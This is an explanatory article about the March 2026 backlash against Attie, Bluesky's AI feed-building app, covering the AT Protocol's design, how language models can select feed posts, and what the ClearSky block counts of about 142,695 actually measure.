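# The backlash against Attie, Bluesky's AI app

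## Bluesky and the announcement of Attie

Bluesky is a social network for short public posts, similar to Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X. On 28 March 2026 the company behind Bluesky announced Attie, a separate app that uses a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to build a stream of posts from a request typed in ordinary words. Within three days more than 140,000 accounts had blocked Attie's profile, and the replies to the announcement were mostly hostile. The reaction was partly due to how Bluesky came to exist and who had moved there by then.

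### From Twitter project to Twitter rival

Bluesky began inside Twitter. In December 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that the company would pay a small team to develop an open standard for social media, which Twitter would eventually use. Jay Graber, a software engineer who had worked on the cryptocurrency Zcash, took charge of the project in August 2021 and incorporated it as an independent company that autumn. After Musk bought Twitter, it cut its remaining ties with Bluesky. The app was at first secondary to the standard. Graber (2026) recalls in *A New Chapter for Bluesky* that the app started as a "reference client", a working program that shows other developers how to use the standard.

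Bluesky opened to invited users in February 2023 and to everyone a year later. Artists, Black users, transgender people, sex workers and furries were among the communities that joined during the invitation period, and the site has kept a left-leaning reputation since. It then grew in bursts. According to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of how newcomers find accounts to follow, Bluesky went from three million users at its public launch to more than 25.9 million by December 2024.

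Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, trace that growth to four events that drew very different groups of users. Most of the accounts created around the public opening in February 2024 used Japanese. When Brazil blocked X at the end of August, nearly half a million new accounts quickly appeared, the great majority of them posting in Portuguese. Most of these users probably returned to X after Brazil lifted the ban in October. A mostly English-speaking wave came in mid-October, after X changed its rules, and a longer one followed the US presidential election in November. Users who joined after the election stayed more active than those from the earlier waves.

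The October wave matters most for the story of Attie, because AI was one of its causes. X made two unpopular changes at almost the same time. It let blocked users see the public posts of people who had blocked them, and it rewrote its terms of service on the use of posts to train AI. heise online's *After controversial changes at X* reported that almost 500,000 users moved to Bluesky in a single day. Entrepreneur's *X Is Making a Controversial Change* (2024) quoted Bluesky's count of more than 1.2 million new users in two days, which brought its total to 12 million. The AI terms gave artists a particular reason to leave. Daily Dot (2024) reported one user's complaint that the new terms had removed the option to keep posts out of AI training. It also reported that another user, an artist, advised posting only cropped pictures on X and using them to draw followers elsewhere.

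No count shows how many of the 1.2 million left because of AI and how many because of the blocking change. Seckin and colleagues attribute the wave to the blocking change. Pinto (2024), in *Bluesky*, a Florida Atlantic University article, attributes it to the training policy, while TechRadar's *X’s controversial changes to blocking and AI training* named both in its headline and called blocking the central one. Even if all of them had come because of AI, they would make up less than 3% of the accounts registered by March 2026, and roughly seven in ten of those accounts did not yet exist in mid-October 2024. These figures do not support the view that Bluesky consists mainly of people who came to avoid AI training, but they are compatible with a vocal group of artists and writers having moved there partly for that reason and having had reason to expect the company to respect it. The company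 encouraged that expectation in November 2024 by stating that it had no intention of training AI on users' posts.

The election brought far more people. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), Bluesky gained a million users in the week after the vote, bringing its total past 15 million. Academics also joined in large numbers, but many kept their Twitter accounts. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked 276,431 academics with Twitter accounts and found that only 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter accounts by early 2025.

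When Attie launched, Bluesky had far more registered accounts than active users. *2025 Transparency Report Overview* (Rodericks, 2026) reports that registered accounts grew from 25 million to 41 million during 2025, and Bluesky (2026) claimed over 43 million in a company post of 19 March. Seckin and colleagues found that about 15% of accounts were active on a given day in early 2025. TheWrap's *Bluesky’s Post-Election Boom Is Fading. Is Its Culture Playing a Role?* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that Bluesky's mobile app had 10.4 million monthly users in June 2026, compared with 302 million for X.

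### Company, app and protocol

The name "Bluesky" can mean more than one thing, and much of the argument about Attie depends on the distinction. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), an independent technical study, calls the social network "Bluesky" and the company "Bluesky PBC". The company is a public-benefit corporation, a type of American business that commits to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. It develops the app most people mean when they say Bluesky. The app runs on the AT Protocol, or atproto, a published technical standard that anyone may build on.

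On an ordinary social network, one company stores the posts, controls who may read them in bulk and supplies the app that displays them. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who worked for Bluesky, describes how the AT Protocol divides that work among separate services. Each user has a repository of small records, and every post, like or follow adds a record to it. The repository sits on a personal data server. Bluesky runs this server for most people, but a user can choose another host, or run a server at home, without losing posts or followers. A service called a relay gathers the changes from all known servers and sends them out as one continuous public stream, which developers call the firehose. Apps use the firehose to assemble what people see on screen, for instance by counting the likes on a post and placing the replies beneath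 it.

The company has no privileged access to any of this. In July 2024, when Bluesky had six million users, maintaining a live copy of every repository on a rented server cost about $153 a month. Profiles, posts, follows and likes are all public. Blocks are public too, because every app that displays the network needs a record of who has blocked whom to keep them apart. Direct messages and the list of accounts a user has muted are among the few exceptions. An outside program therefore needs no special permission to read what someone has posted or liked, and outsiders could count the blocks against Attie within hours.

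Kleppmann and colleagues concede that the company ran most of the services itself in 2024. They still call the system decentralized because it offers a "credible exit", meaning that others could carry on with the same data if the company failed or lost its users' trust. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about a science-communication platform built on the protocol, mentions two initiatives, Blacksky and Eurosky, that are working to make such an exit practical.

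The company uses "Atmosphere" to mean the apps that share the protocol and the people who build and use them. Bluesky is by far the best-known of these apps. In its March post, the company wrote that people used more than a thousand atproto apps each week and that the Atmosphere held about 20 billion public records. One account works across these apps, so a person can sign in to a new one with a Bluesky name and keep the same followers.

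Attie builds on Bluesky's custom feeds. A feed is a list of posts in some order. Bluesky gives each new user two, one with the latest posts from followed accounts and one with popular posts from across the network, but anyone can make others. A developer does this by running a small service called a feed generator, which reads the firehose, picks out posts by whatever rule the developer has set (posts by a chosen group of astronomers that contain a certain hashtag, say) and returns a list of their identifiers. Bluesky's servers turn the identifiers back into full posts and show them to the feed's subscribers. Developers and users had made tens of thousands of such feeds by 2024. Kleppmann and colleagues noted at the time that a feed generator could equally well use machine learning, so the design already allowed for software that selects posts by AI. The work involved held most people back,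 because they had to write code or learn to configure one of the feed-building tools that outside developers offered.

### March 2026

The launch came at the end of an unsettled month for the company. On 9 March Graber announced that she was giving up the post of chief executive to become chief innovation officer, explaining that she was happiest "exploring new ideas" and that a growing company needed an experienced operator. Toni Schneider took over as interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Schneider had run Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and was a partner at the investment firm True Ventures; both had put money into Bluesky. (By late August AT Protocol's *Not Just Us* (2026) was introducing Schneider as "Bluesky CEO", with no "interim".)

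Ten days later the company disclosed that it had raised $100 million in April 2025, almost a year earlier. Bain Capital Crypto led the round, and True Ventures took part. Observer's *Bluesky’s Former CEO Jay Graber Unveils Her First Product* (2026) reported that Schneider said the money would last at least three years. The company was still considering subscriptions and other ways to make money without advertising, and had not decided whether to charge for Attie.

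Graber and Paul Frazee, the chief technology officer, presented Attie on Saturday 28 March at the ATmosphere conference in Vancouver, the annual meeting of people who build on the protocol. The Indian Express' *Bluesky introduces Attie* (2026) reports that attendees were the first to get access to the test version. Attie was the first product of the Exploration Team that Graber had set up in her new job, and it ran on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic.

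The announcement seems to have been well received in the hall, at least by those who posted about it. Nighthaven (2026), in *When the Agents Showed Up*, followed the day remotely through a custom feed of conference posts and found one person calling the demonstration "mindblowing" and a Polish developer comparing the excitement to that of an Apple launch. The conference had 363 people in the room and 465 watching remotely, nearly all of them presumably interested in building things on atproto, so their reaction was a poor guide to what 43 million account holders would think. Trezy, a developer who was in the room, was critical, writing three days later in *The Marshmallow Test* that the talk had begun by celebrating the community's own projects and then signalled that the company was willing to "eat its young".

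### Graber's case for the app

Graber explained the reasons for Attie in an essay on the blog The Liquid Frontier. Graber begins by conceding that AI is undermining people's control over their digital lives even as it adds to it, and that a flood of low-quality generated content is making public networks noisier and less trustworthy just when people need accurate information. Graber argues that the large platforms don't want to fix this. In Graber's account, they use AI to keep people on the site longer and to collect training data, and they shape what people see through systems that users "can't inspect and didn't choose".

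Graber's remedy is to let users direct AI themselves. On an open protocol, they can build their own feeds and software and use AI for their own purposes, such as finding useful posts among the noise. Until recently, the promise that anyone could build on the AT Protocol "really meant 'anyone who can code'". Graber thinks AI tools that write code from a plain description remove that condition, and that the Atmosphere suits these tools unusually well because its data is open and follows a clearly defined format. Attie is the first trial of the idea. It is a separate app, using it is "entirely your choice", and Bluesky's own development will continue as before.

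In the 2024 paper, Kleppmann and colleagues, including Graber, argued that the trouble with social media lay in opaque algorithms under central control, and that algorithms as such were harmless and often helpful. The essay applies the same argument to AI. It is a fairly strong argument for people who object to X or Facebook deciding what they see, because a feed built to a user's own description does give that decision to the user. It has much less to offer people who object to language models themselves, whether because of their training data or their effect on creative work, since control over the model doesn't address those objections. Graber's answer to these critics is that Attie is a separate app, but the separation is limited. heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* reported that feeds made in Attie would later be available inside Bluesky too.

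Press reports of the backlash followed on Monday 30 March. Futurism (2026) contrasted the launch with the company's 2024 statement on AI training, quoted a few scornful replies and doubted that Attie would attract many users even if it were free. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* also warned that Attie might not find an audience on Bluesky. The announcement and the reaction both date from the last days of March 2026, so any source that places them in August is five months late.

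## How Attie turns a request into a feed

Bluesky has published detailed instructions for writing a feed service, but it has only outlined how Attie works internally. Interviews and company posts show the steps a user goes through. How the software carries out those steps must partly be inferred from the protocol's documentation and from Bonsai, a university project that does much the same thing and whose design is public.

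### From sign-in to feed

A user signs in with an existing Bluesky or other Atmosphere account. According to Powered by AI's *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* (2026), a repost of TechCrunch's launch report, Attie can immediately draw on what the user has been talking about and what they like. The user's public records make this possible, but Bluesky has not specified which records Attie reads or how far back it goes. A new account with no posts and few follows would presumably give Attie little information about the user's interests.

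The user then types a request. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* gives two examples from Attie's website: "Show me electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network" and "Builders working on agent infrastructure and open protocol design". A third example, in O'Brien's *Bluesky’s new app is an AI for customizing your feed* (2026), asks for posts about folklore, mythology and traditional music, "especially Celtic traditions".

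Claude turns the user's description into a form a program can apply to posts. Engadget quotes Graber as saying that "the coding agent builds the feed you described". A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs. Attie then retrieves public posts that fit the description and shows them as a feed. Graber compares the process to a conversation, which suggests that a user who dislikes the result can type a correction.

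At launch, all of this happened outside the Bluesky app. Schneider explained in *Conference Takeaways* (2026), a post on a personal blog, that Attie was kept separate because its purpose goes beyond short public posts and because a separate product lets the team experiment quickly without disturbing Bluesky. The feeds probably couldn't be used in Bluesky at launch either. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* reported that they could, but TechCrunch, which had interviewed Schneider, wrote that this would come later, and heise online found no date for it.

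Attie was also in closed beta, so only invited people could use it, and those outside the conference had to join a waiting list. Even if everyone at the conference had tried the app immediately, they would have been far outnumbered by the accounts that blocked it. Nearly all of the people who blocked Attie must have been reacting to the announcement, not to using the app.

### What a feed service does

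Every custom feed on Bluesky reaches the screen by the same route, whatever software chose the posts. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange:

1. A user opens a feed, and the app asks Bluesky's main server for it by its address.
2. The address leads to a short public record in the account of whoever made the feed. The record holds the feed's name and description and points to the server that runs it.
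3. Bluesky's server sends that feed server a request, with a signed token that identifies the user.
4. The feed server returns a list of post addresses in the order in which they should appear. Developers call this list the skeleton.
5. Bluesky's server looks up each address, fills in the text, the author's details and the number of likes, and passes the finished feed to the app.

The feed server returns only addresses, so it doesn't need to keep copies of posts, and most feeds can delete the addresses after 48 hours. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, a newer version of the guide, says that following the full stream of posts can take a lot of computing resources, but that a feed can index only as much of the stream as it needs. A feed server can also receive readers' likes, reposts and other reactions and use them to improve its selection of posts.

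The token in the third step lets one feed show different posts to different people. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers that works this way. When a reader opens it, the server identifies them and chooses which posts to return, which may include posts from accounts they don't follow. Running such a feed involves answering requests, maintaining a pool of candidate posts, and deciding which posts to show each reader. A language model could help with the last task without changing how the other two are done.

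It isn't publicly known whether Attie used this route in March. Feeds that appeared only in Attie could have worked another way, but any feed shown in Bluesky has to answer these requests.

### Where the language model can enter

One possibility is that the model finishes its work before the feed starts running. It would read the request once and write a rule, such as a list of accounts plus some words to look for and some to exclude. An ordinary program would then apply the rule to each new post. The model would run again only when the user wanted a change, so running the feed would take no more computing power than running one that a person wrote by hand. Anyone who could see the rule could check why a post got in.

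But a rule like this matches words rather than meanings, so it misses posts that discuss the subject in unexpected terms and admits posts that use the right word in the wrong sense. It is also easy to abuse. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who run Bluesky feeds, and one described spammers who put the ten most popular hashtags on every post to sell things.

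The model could instead judge the posts themselves. Bluesky's own guide lists language models, along with keyword matching, as a way to filter a feed by topic. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Bluesky that uses a model both to interpret the request and to judge the posts. The system first turns the user's description into a plan, with suggested sources (accounts, hashtags, searches, existing feeds) and preferences about what to include and what to limit, all of which the user can edit. It then collects up to 100 posts per source from the previous 96 hours. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each post from 0 to 10 against the preferences, and the system drops every post that scores zero. It ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, weighted as the user chooses.

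This handles meaning much better, but the cost now depends on the number of posts. A feed with ten sources can start with a thousand posts to score, and Bonsai checks for new ones every half hour. A keyword program can score them for almost nothing, but a language model has to process the text of each one. El Malki and colleagues list cost, delay and safety among the reasons language-model recommenders had not spread widely on social media by 2025.

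The scoring also makes mistakes. Seven people checked 60 posts each, drawn from 14 Bonsai feeds, and found 70% relevant to what the user had asked for. A model had scored every post, but the reviewers rated 16% irrelevant and thought the system should have excluded another 7%. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, and some of the errors may have come from vague instructions. Scoring a post also means sending it to whoever runs the model, which matters in the later dispute over whether reading posts amounts to training on them.

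A developer can combine the two methods by using a simple rule to discard most posts and a model to read the rest. Graber's mention of a coding agent best fits a model that writes the rules once, but a program written by a coding agent can also call a language model for every post. Attie uses Claude to build the feed. Graber and Schneider did not say at launch whether Claude also reads the posts one by one, how often a feed refreshes or whether users can see the rules behind it.

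### One request worked through

The request for electronic music and experimental sound from people in the user's network could become a simple rule: take the last two days of posts from accounts the user follows, keep those that contain "techno", "synth", "ambient" or a similar word, and put the newest first. Each part involves a decision that the user never made.

"People in my network" could mean the accounts the user follows, the accounts that follow the user, or only mutual follows. It could also include friends of friends. A program can compute any of these groups, but they differ greatly in size. Someone who follows 300 accounts, each of which follows 300 others, has up to 90,000 friends of friends. The feed may be empty on most days if the program uses the narrowest reading, while the widest fills it mostly with posts from strangers.

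The musical half of the request is harder to capture with a rule. "House", "garage" and "drone" are musical styles, but a search for those words would also return complaints about rent, posts about car repairs and war news. It would miss a musician's clip captioned "finished this at 3 a.m.", which contains none of the search terms. A model that reads every post would filter out the irrelevant results. If it had only the text, though, it would still miss the clip unless it also took into account that the author usually posts music.

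Even "from" is ambiguous, because a friend may repost a track by someone outside the network. If the user shares the feed, "my network" could still mean the user's own contacts, or the feed could use the token that comes with each request for it to show each reader posts from their own network. The user's request to Attie also doesn't specify whether the newest or the most popular posts should come first.

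Attie may be able to infer some of this from the user's account. If the user mostly replies to mutual follows, those are probably the people meant. It could also prompt the user to clarify. How Attie handles unclear requests isn't public. Bonsai shows its choices on a page where the user can change them, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a tool that shows examples of what a feed would include and leave out, for its maker to confirm. El Malki and colleagues studied 15 people, nearly all academics, who used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. The participants discovered new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

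### Building a feed without Attie

AT Protocol's official tutorial, *Write a Custom Feed*, shows roughly what Attie is meant to replace. It assumes a working knowledge of TypeScript, a programming language for web software. The reader installs several packages, writes a program that reads the stream of new posts, and adds a server that answers Bluesky's requests. The example feed collects posts that contain "chaos" or the singular or plural of "goblin", "gremlin" or "wizard". Once the program works, the reader still has to move it to a public server, keep it running and publish the record that lets people find the feed.

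The finished feed only matches words, so a post about the Washington Wizards, a basketball team, would qualify for the goblin feed. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 1* describes the same problem with a feed for posts containing "triathlon" or "swimbikerun", which let in many irrelevant posts and missed many relevant ones. An app that writes the feed's code doesn't solve the separate problem of choosing good rules.

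The Bluesky app has no feed builder, so most people who make feeds use tools from outside developers to avoid programming. The best known are SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator. SkyFeed hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Of the 24 feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed, only three had built their own systems. One needed to recommend different posts to each reader, and another had to serve a million people at once during major events.

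The tools run the server, but users still have to express what they want as rules. Many feeds depend on regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that even programmers often find hard to read. Some creators had written patterns that worked without quite knowing why, and one therefore changed the settings as little as possible. A model that turns a sentence into a pattern would help such people, and Zhou and colleagues recommend AI assistance for this purpose. Creators would still need the tools for work after a feed exists, such as blocking spammers across several feeds and counting readers.

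It is less certain how many people want to build a feed. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on about 33 million accounts and found that 41,955 had made the 88,302 feeds in their final data set, or roughly one account in 800. The difficulty of building a feed probably explains part of that low figure, but people may also be content with feeds that others have made. Of the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, 77% had ten or fewer. Many custom feeds thus seem to serve their maker and a few others, which is the use Attie was intended for at launch.

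### Quests, games and websites

Quests, Attie's first large addition, came in July 2026. It lets users ask open questions about what people are discussing on Bluesky and the other apps that share its protocol. The company's examples, listed in Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky Expands AI Assistant Attie with Research Feature*, include finding trending topics and identifying influential accounts in a particular field or place. Access was free, and Bluesky let people in gradually from a waiting list. It was also redesigning the app, with a new logo and better accessibility. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) called the change a turn towards social search.

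Quests relies on the model more than a feed does. If Attie builds a poor feed, the user sees some irrelevant posts, but people wrote them and the user can judge each one. An answer about who is influential among marine biologists, for example, depends on how the model weighs followers, replies and expertise, and the user can't easily tell which accounts it overlooked. Graber presented Attie as a defence against misinformation that gives people "the tools to find the truth yourself". To do that, Quests would need to link its answers to the posts they are based on.

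Bluesky next expanded Attie beyond reading, announcing at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference on 15 October that it could make small games, polls, quizzes and websites from a typed description. Chen (2026), in *Bluesky Attie AI Now Generates Games Polls and Websites*, reports that the prompt "Flappy Butterfly" produces a playable game and that a few words about personality types produce a quiz. Schneider calls this "social vibe coding", meaning that Attie's users would make software by describing it to an AI, and would do so with or for a community. The October version was a step towards the company's plan, announced in March, to let people build whole social apps this way.

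According to UA.News' *Bluesky expands Attie for creating websites and games with AI*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, these creations run on the AT Protocol and carry their maker's identity. Attie suggests ideas based on that person's public Bluesky profile. Rose Wang, Bluesky's chief operating officer, argued that the advantage over other AI builders was distribution, since a finished game or poll can go straight to an audience on Bluesky. 24matins' *Attie* (2026) also describes distribution as more important than the tool.

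The feed builder was still a separate beta in September, when Zhou and colleagues noted that people could not reach it from the main Bluesky app. Reports from October differ on whether users still depended on Claude. Chen writes that users could already connect their own AI model or choose one with openly available weights, while UA.News describes this as a future feature.

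## What the block counts measure

Most reports of the reaction to Attie relied on one statistic, the number of Bluesky accounts that had blocked its profile. MediaCat gave it as 142,695 on 31 March 2026, compared with 2,259 followers. People soon disagreed over whether the number showed that a large group of users had rejected the app, or that a few people who maintain shared blocklists had made the decision for everyone else. Which reading is more accurate depends on how Bluesky stores blocks and which of those records a counting service adds up.

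### What a block does

Bluesky introduced blocking in April 2023. According to Bluesky's *Blocking users*, a blocked account can't follow or mention the person who blocked it, or like or reply to their posts. Neither account sees the other's posts while logged in. In a post about the design, Bluesky (2023) pointed out that anyone can get around a block by logging out and reading public posts, but argued that the added friction is often enough to calm a conflict.

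Blocking Attie's profile hid its posts and stopped it from replying, but didn't remove the user's own posts from the public stream that feed-building apps read, though some users may have hoped it would. *New Bluesky AI only slightly less unpopular than JD Vance* reports that Graber later said the company would look into treating these blocks as a preference, which suggests that at launch they didn't affect how the app handled people's posts.

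Each block is a small record in the blocker's repository, almost identical in form to a follow. It contains the blocked account's identifier and the time of the block. Deleting the record removes the block. The record is public so that other people's servers and apps can enforce it. A mute can stay private because it changes only what one person sees.

Before releasing the feature, the company considered publishing blocks as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that lets a program check whether one account blocks another without giving it the full list. The company decided that the extra privacy didn't clearly justify the drawbacks, partly because a determined person could still test a prominent account against every other account on the network. Even under that scheme, outsiders could probably have estimated Attie's block total with about 43 million quick checks.

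### How outsiders count blocks

Counting blocks is much simpler when the records are public. A service copies the repositories or follows the stream of changes to them, then picks out the block records and groups them by blocked account. The number of records that contain Attie's identifier is the number of accounts that have blocked it directly.

ClearSky, the source of most of the Attie figures, began in the summer of 2023 as a way for users to look up whom they had blocked and who had blocked them. *Last Month in Bluesky* (Laurens, 2023) reported that its developer also added a leaderboard of the 20 most-blocked accounts and the 20 that had blocked the most others. Some users objected that the information could help harassers, and the argument went on for days, but the developer refused to take the tool down. Without the leaderboard, journalists could still have reported a large number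 of blocks against Attie, but they would have found it much harder to rank the app just behind JD Vance, the US vice president.

Block counts from such services need a date and the period they cover. GraphTracks' *Bluesky Account Health*, a page advertising a newer tracker, mentions a discussion in which people gave three figures for the same block count (46, 271 and 18) because nobody had specified the period. The period matters less for Attie because nearly all the blocks in the reported totals came within about three days. The totals also count accounts rather than people, and one person can have several accounts.

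### Attie, JD Vance and the White House

The number of users blocking Attie rose very fast at first, then more slowly. Press reports put it at about 125,000 on Monday 30 March and soon afterwards at more than 134,000. Of those blocks, 118,000 came in the busiest 24 hours, an average of about 80 a minute. ForkLog's *Bluesky's AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks* then gave a total of about 141,000, and MediaCat reported 142,695 on 31 March.

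Only Vance had more blocks than Attie. ForkLog, using ClearSky's list of the five most-blocked accounts, put Vance at more than 180,000 and Attie ahead of the White House. Vance had joined Bluesky in June 2025, nine months before Attie's launch. The White House joined that October, and Mediaite's *The White House Joins BlueSky and Instantly Becomes the 2nd-Most Blocked Account* reported that more than 92,000 users had blocked it in less than 48 hours. Mediaite used a different tracker, VQV, but Samaa TV's *Bluesky users are blocking White House in record numbers* quoted about 91,000 from ClearSky. Attie collected more blocks in one day than the White House had in nearly two days.

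Early rates of this kind are a poor guide to later totals. Mediaite expected the White House to overtake Vance, who then had 166,000 blocks, if it kept gaining blocks at the same pace. Five months later Vance was still first with just over 180,000, and the White House had fewer than Attie. Most people who block a prominent account seem to do so soon after they hear about it. Attie was gaining blocks more slowly by 31 March, which fits that pattern.

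Attie's low follower count is weak evidence of how many people wanted the app. ForkLog, which reported 1,500 followers, calculated 94 blocks per follower, and MediaCat's slightly later numbers give a ratio of 63 to one. The White House had about nine blocks per follower in its first days, but it has supporters who will follow it out of loyalty, whereas a new product's profile offers little except product news. Someone who liked the idea of Attie could also join the waiting list without following the profile.

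### How blocklists work

Since September 2023 Bluesky users have also been able to block accounts in bulk. One user creates a moderation list, and others can mute or block everyone on it. Only the creator can decide who is on the list, according to Bluesky's *User lists*. *Moderation Lists*, a guide to one set of these lists, explains that subscribers who block a list also automatically block anyone the creator adds later, and it advises people to look through a list before subscribing.

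Bluesky stores direct blocks and list blocks differently. Suppose Alice blocks Attie directly, while Ben subscribes to a block list of AI accounts that doesn't yet include it. Alice's repository gains a block record containing Attie's identifier. Ben's gains a listblock record, which contains only the list's address. When the list's owner adds Attie, the entry goes into the owner's repository and Ben's doesn't change. Attie's posts are now hidden from both Alice and Ben.

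A program that counts block records with Attie's identifier will count Alice but not Ben. To include Ben, it would have to find every list that contains Attie, collect the subscribers of each, and remove duplicates, including anyone who had also blocked Attie directly. A service can do this because listblock records are public too, but it has to do so deliberately. The developer Kuba Suder explained in a reply to another user that others can track and save list subscriptions, but that subscribing "doesn’t make a separate user block record".

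### Did lists inflate the total?

Applied Humanism's essay *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (30 March 2026) argues that Attie's total might reflect only a dozen or so decisions by blocklist owners. Within hours of the announcement, Attie began to appear on lists with names such as "AI Slop Blocklist" and "AI Hype Ridiculousness". Subscribers to these lists then blocked the profile automatically, in many cases without having heard of it. The essay calls the comparison with Vance a "measurement artifact" because people had blocked Vance individually. MediaCat was more cautious, suggesting that popular AI blocklists may have contributed to the number.

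People added Attie to blocklists, and anyone blocking those lists then blocked Attie too. A few list owners have a lot of influence on Bluesky. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of 34 million users as of 14 April 2025 and found 39,589 blocklists. More than half had no subscribers, while the 100 most popular, owned by 79 people, accounted for two-thirds of subscribers. Mistakes by these owners therefore spread widely. Nearly a third of the users on blocklists had never posted anything, and some of them were on lists meant to stop spam.

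However, Applied Humanism doesn't show that the 142,000 includes list subscribers. Its evidence is that ClearSky displays the lists on which Attie appears. ClearSky does have this feature, and *Bluesky Lists*, a user's guide, recommends it for finding which lists an account is on. But a service can display those lists without counting their subscribers in its block total.

In data from Sokoto and colleagues, the most popular blocklist in April 2025 had 379,036 subscribers. If ClearSky counted a list's subscribers as blocks, every account on that list would have had at least 379,036 blocks, and Vance couldn't have led the leaderboard a year later with about 180,000. This suggests that ClearSky counts only direct blocks. ClearSky's and VQV's counts for the White House closely agree, which suggests that the two services count the same records but doesn't show which ones.

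The check isn't conclusive, because the list may have disappeared or lost most of its subscribers in the intervening year. Services may also differ in what they count. GraphTracks tells customers that being added to a list can cause a sudden rise in their block count, which implies either that its total includes list subscribers or that being listed prompts people to block the account directly. It's therefore unclear which records ClearSky's total includes, but the structure of the records and the size of the largest list both make it more likely that Attie's 142,695 consists of direct blocks.

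Applied Humanism's contrast with Vance fails whether or not ClearSky includes list subscribers in its totals. If it leaves them out, both totals consist of direct blocks. If it includes them, it must do so for Vance too, and political lists had many more subscribers than lists aimed at AI. Among the fifteen most popular lists in April 2025, Sokoto and colleagues found six political ones, with names such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", that had 721,792 subscriptions in total. Four others, which targeted AI-generated content, cryptocurrency or Nazi symbols, had 230,107.

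If the total excludes blocks made through lists, it undercounts the people who were blocking Attie by 31 March. The undercount could be large because some AI blocklists were popular, but many subscribers may also have blocked the profile directly and so already be in the total. A block made through a list would be weaker evidence of a reaction to Attie in particular, because someone who subscribed to an AI blocklist in 2024 had decided to avoid AI accounts in general, and the list's owner later added Attie.

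### Blocking across 34 million accounts

Attie's total is hard to judge without knowing how people normally use the block button. Sokoto and colleagues, a group led from City St George's, University of London, provide the most complete picture. They downloaded every user's repository, including 1.3 billion posts and 2.2 billion follows, and used software to classify the posts by topic and toxicity and the users by political leaning. The political labels are rough, and the researchers agreed with them for 76 of the 100 users they checked by hand. The block counts come directly from the records and don't depend on these classifications.

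The data contained 119 million direct blocks. Lists had created another 16 billion pairs of blocking and blocked accounts, more than a hundred times as many, so a tracker's total depends heavily on whether it includes them. Only 12.6% of users had ever blocked anyone directly, and 2.5% subscribed to a blocklist. The typical blocker had blocked two accounts. A small minority had blocked far more, and one account whose only posts were three tests had blocked almost two million others.

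At least one other user had directly blocked 27.6% of users. Half of these had only one block against them, and 95% had about 35 or fewer. The most-blocked account, with 78,655 blocks, belonged to an American journalist known for controversial writing about transgender issues. Attie's total was nearly twice that. If that total consists of direct blocks, Attie drew far more than any account had in Bluesky's first two years, and among accounts that joined later, only Vance's had drawn more.

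Attie also drew blocks unusually quickly. Users across the network made 119 million blocks between the introduction of blocking and the date of the snapshot, an average of about 166,000 a day. Attie received 118,000 within 24 hours, about 70% of that average. The comparison somewhat overstates how unusual this was, because the network and its daily number of blocks grew over those two years.

Blocks also depend heavily on visibility. Sokoto and colleagues trained a model to predict which users had at least one direct block against them, and it was right about 74% of the time. It relied mostly on how many followers and likes a user had and how much they posted, and much less on how toxic their posts were. Toxicity and political content still made some difference when the researchers compared blocked and unblocked users with similar visibility. A high block total therefore reflects how many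 people have come across an account as well as how many dislike it. The company's announcement of Attie, and the argument that followed, drew attention to the profile from far more people than its 2,259 followers.

Sokoto and colleagues also compared users who had reached a certain number of blocks with similar users who had none, following both groups for four weeks. The blocked users went on to post more and gain more followers and likes. The researchers suggest that blocks may draw attention to an account and rally its supporters, though a public row could also produce both the blocks and the new followers. The blocked users were mostly people with allies and opponents, so the result may not apply to a company's app. Still, it means the number of blocks alone is a poor basis for predicting that Attie would fail.

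### What share of users blocked Attie?

The 142,695 blocks can look negligible or substantial depending on the comparison group. They equal 0.33% of Bluesky's 43 million registered accounts, but 9.5% of the 1.5 million daily users reported for September 2025. Other comparisons give percentages between these two, except for one that is below 0.33%.

| Group | Size | Attie's blocks as a share |
|---|---|---|
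| Identifiers in the account directory, 2026 | 66.9 million | 0.21% |
| Registered accounts, March 2026 | 43 million | 0.33% |
| Monthly users of the mobile app, June 2026 | 10.4 million | 1.4% |
| Accounts with ten or more posts, April 2025 | 4.7 million | 3.0% |
| Accounts that had blocked anyone directly, April 2025 | 4.3 million | 3.3% |
| Daily users, September 2025 | 1.5 million | 9.5% |

Comparing the blocks with all registered accounts makes the reaction look too small, because the total includes people who tried Bluesky once and never came back. They couldn't have blocked Attie because they weren't there to hear about it. The number of accounts is also uncertain. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million identifiers in the directory that Bluesky uses to locate accounts, over 50% more than the company's own figure from March. Some of the difference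 may come from later sign-ups, and some probably comes from spam accounts and people who registered more than once or have since left.

Comparing the blocks with daily users probably overstates the share who blocked Attie. The blocks accumulated over three days, and different people use Bluesky on different days, so more than 1.5 million people may well have visited in that time. The 1.5 million figure also dates from six months before the launch, so the daily share for March 2026 is unknown. The number of daily users also depends on what counts as use. If 15% of the 43 million accounts were active each day, the rate Seckin and colleagues found for early 2025, Bluesky would have 6.5 million daily users, and Attie's blocks would equal only 2.2% of that number.

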